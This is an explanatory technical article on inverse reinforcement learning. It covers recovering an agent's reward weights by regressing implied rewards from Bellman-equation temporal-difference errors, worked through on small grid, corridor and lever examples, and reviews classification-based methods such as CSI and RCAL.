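# Inferring another agent's reward from temporal-difference errors

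## What it means to infer another agent's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring which reward an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. Economists face it when they watch workers choose between job offers and want to know what the workers care about. Engineers face it when they record skilled helicopter pilots and want a machine to fly as well as they do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives both examples. In each, the record contains situations, choices and what happened next, but never the reward. The problem drew attention in AI safety largely because Stuart Russell proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values, as Owain Evans and a co-author recount in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research.

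One method for inferring another agent's reward is based on temporal-difference errors. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually use these errors to learn the value of each situation, or how good it is, from known rewards. The inverse method takes the values as known and solves for the rewards.

### States, rewards and values

An agent starts in cell A of a six-cell grid and moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Cell B holds a puddle and cell C holds the last pellet. The game ends when the agent eats the pellet. A second agent watches from outside.

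| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B (puddle) | C (pellet) |
| D | E | F |

The agent outside the grid is the observer, and the one inside it is the observed agent. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) uses the field's usual names, "learner" and "expert", but the agent in the grid need not be an expert.

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Here the state is just the agent's cell, but if the grid had two pellets, the state would also have to include which of them remain. An action is a move. The transitions are the rule that links a state and an action to the next state. In this grid every move succeeds, but in general the rule gives only probabilities. For example, in the grid experiments in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), each move had a 30% chance of failing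 and becoming a random move.

The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. Suppose the agent receives 10 for eating the pellet, −2 for stepping into the puddle, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a pellet eaten on the fourth step counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 at the start. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

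The agent has two sensible routes to the pellet. The short one goes through the puddle and is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The dry one, through D, E and F, takes two more steps but is worth 7.29, so an optimal agent takes it. The observer sees the agent take this detour. It knows the layout of the grid and, for now, the discount factor, but it doesn't know the rewards of 10 for the pellet and −2 for the puddle.

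The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as it usually does. The state value V(s) is the expected sum when the agent acts as usual from s onward. If the agent always takes the best action, V(s) is the largest of the action values in s. If it chooses at random, V(s) is their average, weighted by how often it takes each action. In the grid, Q(A, right) is 7 and Q(A, down) is 7.29, so the agent moves down and V(A) is 7.29. The agent also has a value for moving right from A, but it never makes that move, so the observer never sees what would follow.

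### The Bellman equation and learning forwards

Nobody has to add up a whole future to find these values. The value of an action is the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of the state where the action leads. This is the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. A state where the episode has ended has value zero. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) includes this in its equation by multiplying V(s′) by a marker that is 0 when the step ends the episode and 1 otherwise. For an agent that always takes the best action, the second half of the definition is V(s) = max Q(s,a), where the maximum is over the actions available in s.

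The moves that matter in the grid have these values:

| Move | Reward | Value of the next cell | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| A to B (puddle) | −2 | 10 | 7 |
| D to E | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| E to F | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B to C (pellet) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| F to C (pellet) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the last number equals the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell. Once the rewards and the policy are fixed, only one set of values satisfies this equation. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the Q of a given policy is the unique solution of its Bellman equation. To see why, suppose two bounded functions both satisfy the equation, and let D be the largest gap between them. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and shows that the gap at any state and action is at most γD. So D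 is at most γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero and the two functions are the same.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of the grid can still learn these values by trial and error. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents the usual technique as a combination of two older ideas. Monte Carlo methods learn from raw experience without a model of the environment, but they have to wait for the outcome of an episode. Dynamic programming updates each estimate using other estimates, but it needs a model. Temporal-difference learning updates estimates in the same way but from raw experience, so it needs no model and can learn before the episode ends.

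After each step the agent compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

where r is the reward that has just arrived. The agent then moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards the target r + γV(s′). Because this target itself contains an estimate, V(s′), researchers call it a bootstrapped target. The simplest method in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, TD(0), keeps only state values and puts V(s) where Q(s,a) stands here.

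Suppose that early in training the agent in the grid estimates Q(E, right) at 5 and V(F) at 8. It moves right from E and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the error is 2.2, and with α = 0.5 the agent raises Q(E, right) to 6.1. It then moves up from F and eats the pellet. The target is now 10 and the old estimate was 8, so Q(F, up) rises to 9, and V(F) with it. The next time the agent moves right from E, the target is 8.1, and Q(E, right) rises from 6.1 to 7.1. The pellet's reward affects the estimates for earlier cells one cell at a time, until Q(E, right) settles at 9 and V(F) at 10. The error for moving right from E is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. In a random environment, individual errors would keep fluctuating, but they would average zero for each state and action.

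Temporal-difference learning was in use before it had a name. Sutton, who set out the general method in 1988, identified its earliest well-known use as Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. Sutton argued that such methods converge faster and make better use of experience than methods that wait for the final result. In all of this work, the learner receives rewards from outside and has to estimate the values.

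### From behaviour back to reward

Russell posed the opposite problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use it for apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from a demonstrator, and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They derived three algorithms. The first two assume that the agent's entire policy is known. One of these assigns a separate reward to each of finitely many states, and the other uses a reward function of restricted form over a state space that may be infinite. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what an observer usually has. They also identified a lasting difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and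 Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this point back to Russell's 1998 paper.

The main reason to recover an agent's reward rather than copy its moves is that the reward remains useful when the environment changes. If somebody shifts the pellet to another cell, "down, right, right, up" is useless, while "10 for a pellet, −2 for a puddle" still predicts where the agent will go. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that even a slight change in the environment can spoil a learned policy, whereas the reward carries over. Abbeel and Ng go further and describe the whole field of reinforcement learning as resting on the premise that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That premise is about tasks, and an observer who wants to understand a particular animal or person also has to assume that it has a stable reward of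 this kind.

The restricted form that Ng and Russell used for large state spaces, a weighted sum of chosen functions, became the usual one. The observer picks a short list of measurements of a step, the reward features f, and assumes that the reward is

R(s,a) = w · f(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_k f_k(s,a)

with unknown reward weights w. In the grid, one feature could be 1 when the agent eats a pellet and 0 otherwise, and a second could do the same for puddles. A step into the puddle then has features (0, 1), and the observed agent's true weights are (10, −2).

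Driving shows why a linear reward appeals to engineers. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane. Drivers can easily name these considerations, but Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers themselves, did not believe they could put a number on each. With a linear reward, a person names the features and the weights are learned from data. A linear reward also reduces the number of unknowns. The grids in their experiments had 128 by 128 cells, so giving each cell its own reward would require 16,384 values. They instead divided each grid into 64 square regions with one feature each, so they needed only 64 weights.

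A linear reward also makes the mathematics easier, because a discounted sum of weighted features is the same as a weighted sum of discounted features. On the dry route the agent meets one pellet on its fourth step and no puddle, so the discounted totals are (0.729, 0). On the short route they are (0.9, 1). The values of the two routes are therefore 0.729w₁ and 0.9w₁ + w₂, and the agent's detour implies that the first is at least as large as the second. Each observed preference thus becomes a linear inequality in the weights, which standard optimisation software handles well. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimisation models, still presents inverse reinforcement learning as a convex problem with known features, a linear reward and linear Bellman constraints. If the observer leaves out a feature the agent cares about, however,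 the linear form has no weight to represent it. Researchers have also used neural networks for the reward, so that they don't have to choose the features.

The older way to find the weights is to guess and check. The observer proposes a reward, solves the entire control problem for it, compares the resulting behaviour with what it saw, and adjusts the proposal. With trial weights of (10, −1), for instance, the best path in the grid runs through the puddle, the observed agent did not go that way, and so the observer has to try again. Abbeel and Ng proceed like this, with a full reinforcement learning run for each new set of weights, and they promise only a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's, not the true reward. Economists have a counterpart in John Rust's algorithm of 1987, which by Kang's account solves the Bellman equation afresh for every candidate reward; the cost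 grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so that ten variables at ten levels each already make ten billion states. The other route turns the Bellman equation around. If the observer somehow has Q, then V follows from it, and the reward is what remains after a subtraction:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

There is no need to solve a control problem again for each guess at the reward, and if the reward is linear, the rest is a regression to find the weights with the smallest temporal-difference errors. *IQ-Learn* (2021) similarly avoids recomputing values for each new reward by working with Q directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first estimates the policy from the observed choices, then derives a Q-function from the policy, and finally obtains the reward through the Bellman equation.

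In the grid, the subtraction recovers the agent's reward exactly if the values are right. For the move into the puddle it gives 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2, the agent's true dislike of getting wet. But wrong values can produce a misleading answer. An observer who correctly puts Q(E, right) at 9 but thinks that cell F is worth only 5 would compute 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and would conclude that the agent enjoys stepping onto bare floor. In forward learning, rewards from the environment correct such mistakes. The observer receives no rewards, and it can see neither the other agent's values nor the pellet's worth. The inference therefore depends on whose value function the observer uses and what reason there is to think that function is right.

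## Solving for reward weights from temporal-difference errors

Suppose the observer already has the observed agent's Q and trusts it, so that only the regression for the weights remains. The record is a list of transitions, each with a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and the reward features f of that step. Because Q stays fixed, the observer can work out Q(s,a) and V(s′) for every transition before it knows anything about the reward. It then writes the temporal-difference error with w·f in place of the reward it never saw:

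δ(w) = w·f + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

The best weights are those that make the average of δ² over the record as small as possible.

### The regression

The weights appear only in the first term. The other two terms combine into one known number per transition, the implied reward:

y = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

The error is then δ(w) = w·f − y, where w is the vector of reward weights, f is the vector of reward features, and y is the implied reward, which is known. Minimising the average squared error is an ordinary least squares regression of y on f. The regression has no intercept unless the observer includes a feature that equals 1 on every step.

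Let F be the matrix with one row of features per transition, and let y now stand for the whole column of implied rewards. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the usual equations and their solution:

FᵀF w = Fᵀy, so w = (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀy

FᵀF has one row and one column per feature, however many states the environment has.

An observer that sees transitions one at a time can take gradient steps instead:

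w ← w − η δ(w) f

where η is a small step size. If the predicted reward is higher than the implied one, δ is positive and the step lowers the weight of every feature that was present. Weights of absent features stay where they are.

*A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) gets Q from a classification step, then runs a regression of this kind. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes the rearrangement behind this regression as a reversed Bellman equation.

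### A corridor with two features

A corridor has two cells, A and B, followed by a goal where the episode ends. In each cell the agent can go forward or stay. Reaching the goal earns a pellet worth 10, and every action, including staying, adds −1 to the reward. The features are (pellet, step), the true weights are (10, −1), and γ is 0.9.

Going forward from B earns 10 − 1 = 9. The best the agent can do from B is therefore 9, and staying there for one step is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Going forward from A also costs 1 and leads to B, so it is worth 7.1 as well. Staying in A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39. An observer that knows these four values can fill in this table:

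| Move | Features | Q(s,a) | γV(s′) | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, forward | (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | (0, 1) | 7.1 | 8.1 | −1 |
| A, forward | (0, 1) | 7.1 | 8.1 | −1 |
| A, stay | (0, 1) | 5.39 | 6.39 | −1 |

With one transition of each kind, the equations FᵀF w = Fᵀy are

w₁ + w₂ = 9
w₁ + 4w₂ = 6

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₂ = −1 and therefore w₁ = 10, so the regression recovers the true weights exactly. In the table, only the step weight contributes to the last three rows, so w₂ is the average of their implied rewards. w₁ is what remains of the top row's implied reward after subtracting the step weight's contribution.

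The gradient method reaches the same answer more slowly. With η = 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, the move from B to the goal has an error of −9, which raises both weights to 0.9. The move from A to B then has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an implied reward of −1. The error is 1.9, so the step weight falls to 0.71 while the pellet weight stays at 0.9. Further passes through the table bring the weights to (10, −1).

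The observer needs only two of the four rows, those for the forward moves, which are the only moves an optimal agent would make. The final move alone is not enough, because it gives only the equation w₁ + w₂ = 9, and FᵀF then has no inverse.

An error in Q usually leaves temporal-difference errors that remain after the regression. Suppose the observer sets Q(A, forward) to 8.1 instead of 7.1, and so overestimates V(A) too. The implied reward for going forward from A rises to 0, and the implied reward for staying in A falls to 5.39 − 7.29 = −1.9. These two mistakes nearly cancel in the regression, which returns (9.97, −0.97), but temporal-difference errors of almost 1, with opposite signs, remain on the two moves from A. Large remaining errors like these show that Q, the features or the value given to the next state is wrong, but not which one.

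### Why the value function has to stay fixed

The regression requires a fixed Q. If the observer fits Q along with the weights, it can set both to zero, which makes every error 0 + 0 − 0 and perfectly fits any record of any agent. It can also pick any other weights and solve the Bellman equation for them, and the resulting Q leaves no errors either. The observer therefore can't choose between sets of weights using the temporal-difference error alone, and everything it learns about the agent from the regression comes from Q.

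Letting Q change even slightly makes the inferred reward weights wrong. For example, an observer might fit only the move from B to the goal, starting both weights at 0 and Q(B, forward) at its correct value of 9, and adjusting all three by gradient descent with the same step size. Each step raises each weight and lowers Q by the same amount, so the predicted reward rises twice as fast as Q falls, until both equal 6. The error is then zero, and the observer concludes that the move is worth 6 to the agent instead of 9.

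Programmers prevent this with a stopped gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing how to adjust the parameters. In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues stop the gradient on both value terms of what they call the inverse temporal-difference loss, so that the loss changes only the reward side. Their method also learns the reward features, and it uses a vector of successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of those features, instead of the single number Q in the regression above. They note that with only one observed agent, the method reduces to finding a reward that explains Q.

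Forward learning has a related technique, the target network, a second copy of the value function that supplies the value of the next state and changes more slowly than the copy in training. Deep Q-learning updates the target periodically, while many other methods make it a moving average of the trained copy. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyses the case where Q is a weighted sum of features. While the target stays fixed, the learner also has an ordinary least-squares problem, but the rewards are known and the weights of Q are unknown. Without a target network, this kind of Q-learning can fail to converge. Lee proves that, under explicit conditions on the step size and the update matrices, it converges if the learner updates the target rarely enough or averages it slowly enough. The limit is an exact solution of the projected Bellman equation, which is the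 Bellman equation restricted to value functions that the features can represent.

Kang points out that target networks stabilize the updates without changing what they converge to, which is a serious limitation for the observer. Suppose it infers weights from a frozen Q, recomputes Q from those weights, and repeats. If the first Q was consistent with some set of weights, Q and the inferred weights will never change. For example, an observer that starts with Q at zero infers weights of zero, then computes a Q of zero again. Freezing Q helps only if Q comes from a better source than the regression.

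One such source is the agent's choices. A common model treats the agent as soft-optimal, choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. With the values in the corridor table, a soft-optimal agent goes forward 87% of the time from B and 85% of the time from A. If all values were zero, it would go forward only half the time, so a long record of mostly forward moves rules out the all-zero solution. To use this information, Filos and colleagues alternate between fitting the value side to the agents' choices and fitting the reward side to the values.

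Choices alone still don't fully determine the reward, because they depend only on differences between action values within a state, and adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives an extreme example. If the reward can be any function of state and action, then a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability explains the behaviour perfectly, with future value set to zero. Under this reward, the agent in the corridor goes forward only because going forward is itself rewarding.

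Using only a few features can rule out that explanation. The logarithmic reward would be −0.17 for going forward from A and −1.88 for staying there. Both moves have features (0, 1), so no weights can give them different rewards. But with enough features to distinguish every state and action, the regression could reproduce the logarithmic reward exactly.

### The value of the next state

To compute the implied reward, the observer needs V(s′) as well as Q(s,a). It can get V(s′) from Q in three common ways, each of which assumes something different about what the agent's values include:

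| Value of the next state | Formula | What the agent's values include |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′ | Rewards, if it always acts optimally from then on |
| Action taken | Q(s′,a′) for the action it took next | Rewards it will actually collect, mistakes included |
| Soft maximum | τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) | Rewards plus a bonus for random choice |

In the soft maximum, τ is the temperature. A soft-optimal agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), so a higher τ makes its choices more random.

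The maximum and the action taken give the same value if the agent never makes mistakes, but they differ if it does. Suppose the agent in the corridor tries to go forward from B but accidentally stays there one time in five, and that its values take this into account. V(B) is then 8.54 instead of 9, and both Q(A, forward) and Q(B, stay) are 6.68. If the observer uses the maximum, the implied reward for going from A to B is 6.68 − 0.9 × 9 = −1.42, which overestimates the penalty for a step by 42%. If it uses the action taken, the implied reward is −1.42 four times out of five and 0.67 otherwise. The average is −1, which is correct, but the data are noisier and the observer needs a record of what the agent did next.

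The soft maximum comes from models in which an agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. It also comes from economists' models in which the agent always picks the best option, but each option's appeal varies from moment to moment for reasons nobody else can see. Kang proves that these models lead to the same equations when their scales match, so nobody can distinguish them using only a record of states and actions.

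The soft maximum is never below the hard maximum, and exceeds it by at most the temperature τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The gap is largest when all actions are equally good. With four actions and τ = 1, the largest gap is log 4 = 1.39. If γ = 0.9, an observer that uses the wrong maximum can therefore get the implied reward wrong by up to 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25.

That can be enough to reverse a conclusion. For example, an agent whose values include the randomness bonus might walk through an open space where every step has a reward of −1 and all four directions are always equally good. An observer that subtracts the hard maximum would infer a reward of −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 per step and conclude that the agent enjoys walking. The error is smaller in the corridor, which has only two actions, of clearly different value. There, if an agent of this kind has true weights of (10, −1), the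 observer infers weights of (9.85, −0.85).

These errors scale with the temperature, which can't be inferred from the agent's choices alone, because doubling the temperature and every reward leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* sets the temperature to 1 and measures the reward in units of the temperature, so an error of 1.25 means 1.25 times the agent's actual temperature.

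Agents that choose by the soft-optimal rule can differ in what their values include, so the rule alone doesn't determine which next-state value to use. Filos and colleagues assume soft-optimal choices but let values count only the rewards the agents will go on to collect, so they use the value of the next action taken. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) also fits Q with the soft-optimal rule, but then subtracts the discounted hard maximum. This suits an agent that makes mistakes but plans as if it won't. If the agent's values include the randomness bonus instead, the regression makes every implied reward too high, except where the episode ends.

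An observer that has recorded the next action can also use it to compute the soft maximum. Kang shows that at temperature 1, the soft maximum equals Q(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′) for every action a′, where π(a′|s′) is the probability that the agent chooses a′ in state s′. In the open space, the agent chooses each direction with probability 1/4, so the correction is log 4, which is the difference between the soft and ordinary maximums.

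### When the next state is random

With the clumsy agent, the implied rewards were noisy but still correct on average. Least squares works well with such noise in the dependent variable. Noise in the explanatory variables is more harmful, and it appears whenever a reward feature depends on a partly random next state.

Suppose an agent pulls a lever, which yields a prize worth 1 half the time, and the episode ends either way. The only feature is 1 if the prize arrives and 0 otherwise, so its true weight is 1. The average reward for a pull is 0.5, so Q is 0.5. Because the episode ends after the pull, the implied reward equals Q, which is 0.5 whether or not the prize arrives. Without a prize, the regression predicts 0 for any weight, so only the pulls with a prize affect the fit. The best fit to those is a weight of 0.5, half the true value. If the prize arrived one time in ten, the weight would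 be 0.1. These errors occur even though Q is exact, and more data would not correct them.

The bias can be far worse when the prize affects what happens next. Suppose the prize also opens a door to a room worth 5 to the agent, while the episode still ends if no prize comes. The lever is now worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.75. After a prize, the implied reward is 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75, which becomes the weight. An observer would conclude that the agent dislikes a prize it actually values at 1.

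Both results follow from splitting the squared error into two parts. For a given state and action, its average over next states is

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(w·f + γV(s′))

The true weights make E[δ] zero, but the regression minimises the whole sum, so it also favours weights that reduce the variance. With the door in place, good luck brings both the prize and the valuable room. A negative weight on the prize partly cancels the value of the room, so the total varies less.

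Replacing each feature with its expected value given the state and action fixes the problem. In both lever examples, the expected feature is 0.5 on every pull. The implied reward also averages 0.5 in both; with the door, this is halfway between −1.75 and 2.75. Regressing the implied reward on the expected feature therefore gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, the true weight.

The observer can achieve the same without knowing the probabilities. It chooses some quantities z that depend only on the state and action, one for each feature, and looks for the weights that satisfy

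Σ z (w·f − y) = 0

over the record. Once the agent has acted, the luck of the draw is unrelated to z, so it averages out of the sum. For the lever, z can simply be 1. The weight is then the average implied reward divided by the average feature, which again gives 1. Statisticians call z an instrumental variable. It has to be related to the expected features, and the expected features have to vary enough across states and actions to be told apart. If a bell always had the same chance of ringing as the prize had of arriving, no instrument could separate the weight of the bell from that of the prize.

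Forward learning has had the same problem for decades. Its unknowns are the weights of the value function, and its explanatory variables include the features of whichever next state occurred. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) calls this an error-in-variables problem, and *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* (2013) explains that ordinary least squares is unreliable here because the noise may be correlated with the inputs. In *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, Bradtke and Barto (1996) introduced an algorithm that solves this problem and proved that it converges with probability one when the value function is linear in its parameters. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows that the version of this algorithm for action values amounts to using the features of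 the current state and action as instruments.

The inverse regression needs the same care whenever its features describe outcomes. If moves sometimes fail, "the agent ate the pellet" is a random feature even for a fixed state and action. Senadeera and colleagues use features of this kind. Their features compare the state before the observed agent's move with the state after the learning agent's reply, which is sometimes random. They also store each distinct transition only once for this regression, which discards how often each outcome occurred. An observer would need those frequencies to average out the randomness.

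### The double-sampling problem

A better-known difficulty has the same cause and arises when a learner trains Q itself, rather than reward weights, by minimising the squared temporal-difference error. Kang shows that, on average, this squared error equals the squared Bellman error, which the learner wants to reduce, plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Training can therefore lower the total by making the values of the possible next states closer together than they should be.

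Suppose a move with no reward leads half the time to a room where the agent collects 10 and half the time to a room where it collects nothing, and the episode then ends. The rooms are worth 10 and 0, so with γ = 0.9 the move is worth 4.5. A learner that knows the rewards and minimises the squared temporal-difference error over an unlimited record correctly values the move at 4.5 but values the rooms at 7.76 and 2.24. An observer that used these values in its own regression would infer a reward of 7.76 in the better room, where the agent receives 10.

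In 1995, Baird proposed a remedy in which the learner draws two independent next states for the same state and action, computes an error from each, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one. Because the draws are independent, the product averages to the squared Bellman error with no variance term. But the learner has to be able to repeat the same situation. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that most systems don't allow this without a simulator or a way to go back a step. An observer usually has only logged data, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that a source of paired next states can't be built from such data. Another approach trains an additional function to estimate and remove the variance. This turns the minimisation into a minimax problem over two functions, which is generally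 no longer convex if Q is a neural network.

When Q is fixed and the features depend only on the state and action, the reward regression avoids double-sampling bias because the only variance comes from γV(s′), which doesn't depend on the weights. If the features are random given the state and action, the w·f term makes the variance depend on the weights, which biases the regression even with a perfect Q. The observer then needs expected features or instrumental variables.

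Other ways of inferring rewards don't avoid this problem so easily. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) also use least squares in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, but without feature weights. They estimate the agent's policy and choose, from all the rewards that would explain it, the one with the smallest average square. Their unknown function of the state appears at both the current and the next state, so it affects the variance directly. They note that a single observed next state no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the equations they must solve. They handle this by tracking the required averages with separate estimates that update faster than the main one.

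If the outcome of every action is certain, there is no variance to remove. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about double sampling, and it applies equally to random features, so plain least squares was enough in the corridor.

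## First view: the agent's choices reveal its value function

The Q needed for the regression can come from the agent's choices. A classifier can learn to predict those choices from the state. Most classifiers score each action and predict the one with the highest score. On the first view, these scores are the agent's action values, so the implied rewards can be computed from them.

### The case for reading scores as values

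*Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes a classifier's scores as "curiously reminiscent" of an action-value function. The resemblance can be made exact. Let q be any scores at all, and define a reward from them:

R_C(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[max q(s′,a′)]

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation of an agent that always takes the best action. That equation has only one solution, so q is the optimal action-value function for the reward R_C. In the doctoral thesis *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) concludes that the classifier's policy is optimal for R_C. If the classifier predicts the agent perfectly, the observer therefore has a reward that makes the agent's behaviour optimal and a value function that fits that reward.

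If the agent is soft-optimal, its choices also show how strongly it prefers one action to another. The agent in the corridor goes forward from B 87% of the time and stays 13%. The logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies is 1.9, which is the difference between the two action values, 9 and 7.1. A classifier that predicts probabilities has to reproduce this gap to fit the record.

The approach also takes little computation, since it needs no simulator, and the observer can use whichever classifier suits the data. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) propose a globally convergent gradient method that keeps these advantages and recovers the reward or Q from recorded behaviour. It drops some of the restrictions, requiring neither a linear reward nor explicit estimates of the transition probabilities.

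### Classification followed by regression

Klein and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Cascaded Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CSI). It first trains a classifier on the demonstrator's states and actions and keeps the classifier's scores, q. It then computes an implied reward for each transition in a recorded set, using the highest score in the next state as that state's value. Finally, it trains a regression to predict the implied reward from the state and action. The regression averages over the possible next states, so the observer doesn't need to know their probabilities. Ideally, the recorded transitions include moves the demonstrator would not make.

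Suppose that the observer of the corridor sees the agent go forward every time, and that its classifier gives a score of 1 to going forward and 0 to staying. With γ = 0.9, the scores imply these rewards:

| Move | Score | Discounted best next score | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, forward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| A, forward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A, stay | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

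If the record contains only the forward moves, the regression on the pellet and step features returns weights of (0.9, 0.1). An agent with these weights would like taking steps and have no reason to go forward, because staying in B for one step is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as reaching the pellet at once. The inferred reward makes every policy equally good, so it doesn't explain the agent's choices.

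For each action that the demonstrator did not take in a recorded state, Klein's heuristic adds an artificial example whose reward is 1 less than the lowest implied reward in the record. In the corridor the lowest is 0.1, so both staying moves get −0.9, which happens to match the table. The regression now returns (1.57, −0.57), and an agent with these weights goes forward.

The true weights are (10, −1), however, so the inferred ones make a pellet worth fewer than three steps instead of ten. The error has no effect in this corridor, but it would in a longer one where the agent could also leave at any time, ending the episode with no further reward. There, the true agent would walk up to seven moves to reach the pellet, while the inferred weights predict at most two.

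CSI comes with a guarantee. Let R̂ be the reward that the regression returns. Averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits, the gap between the best achievable value under R̂ and the value of the demonstrator's policy under R̂ is at most

(ε_C Δq + ε_R (1 + C)) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_C is the classifier's error rate on those states, Δq is the largest spread between scores within a state, and ε_R is the regression error. C grows when the best policy for R̂ leads to states that the demonstrator rarely visits. With γ = 0.9, Δq = 1, a perfect regression and a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, the demonstrator falls short by at most 0.5. If neither step makes errors and the demonstrator visits every state, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one for R̂. This rules out an all-zero reward, under which every policy would be optimal.

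This inequality does not include the true reward. The theorem guarantees that the demonstrator looks nearly optimal under the recovered reward, and the corridor weights of (1.57, −0.57) fully satisfy that condition. Klein also notes that the spread Δq can be normalised, since the classifier only compares scores within a state. Normalising does not harm action prediction, but it rescales every inferred weight. The guarantee doesn't cover the heuristic either, so Klein tested the heuristic by experiment.

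In the first experiment, a car in a valley has to reverse up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. The observer received between 10 and 300 transitions, all from runs that started on the far slope, so the demonstrations left a region of positions and speeds unexplored. Klein then trained a new driver on the recovered reward and counted its steps to the goal from random starting points. With 30 transitions or more, the new driver did nearly as well as the demonstrator. In the same test, SCIRL, a related algorithm from the same group, matched CSI's results from 30 transitions on, and a classifier that only copied actions did clearly worse than SCIRL. Inferring a reward therefore helped the learner act well where it had seen no demonstration.

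The second experiment used a simulated three-lane motorway. The demonstrator's reward was 1 for driving at top speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision. The environment had 3,645 state-action pairs, and the largest record held 400 transitions. CSI's drivers earned slightly more true reward than SCIRL's once the record had at least 49 transitions.

Both experiments measure how well a policy performs, and a policy can perform well even if the reward behind it is wrong. For soft-optimal agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities, used as a reward, gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the normalised reward does, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Driving well on the same motorway therefore can't show that the observer has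 found what the driver cares about.

### Choosing among scores by the size of the reward

Many different scores predict the same actions, so it is natural to look for a principle that chooses among them. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, proposed to prefer scores that imply small rewards. Their algorithm, RCAL, starts from a classifier that tries to score the demonstrator's action at least 1 higher than any other. It then adds a penalty equal to λ times the average of

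|q(s,a) − γ max q(s′,a′)|

over all recorded transitions, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty connects the scores of successive states, which an ordinary classifier treats separately. The justification is an assumption that the unknown reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere.

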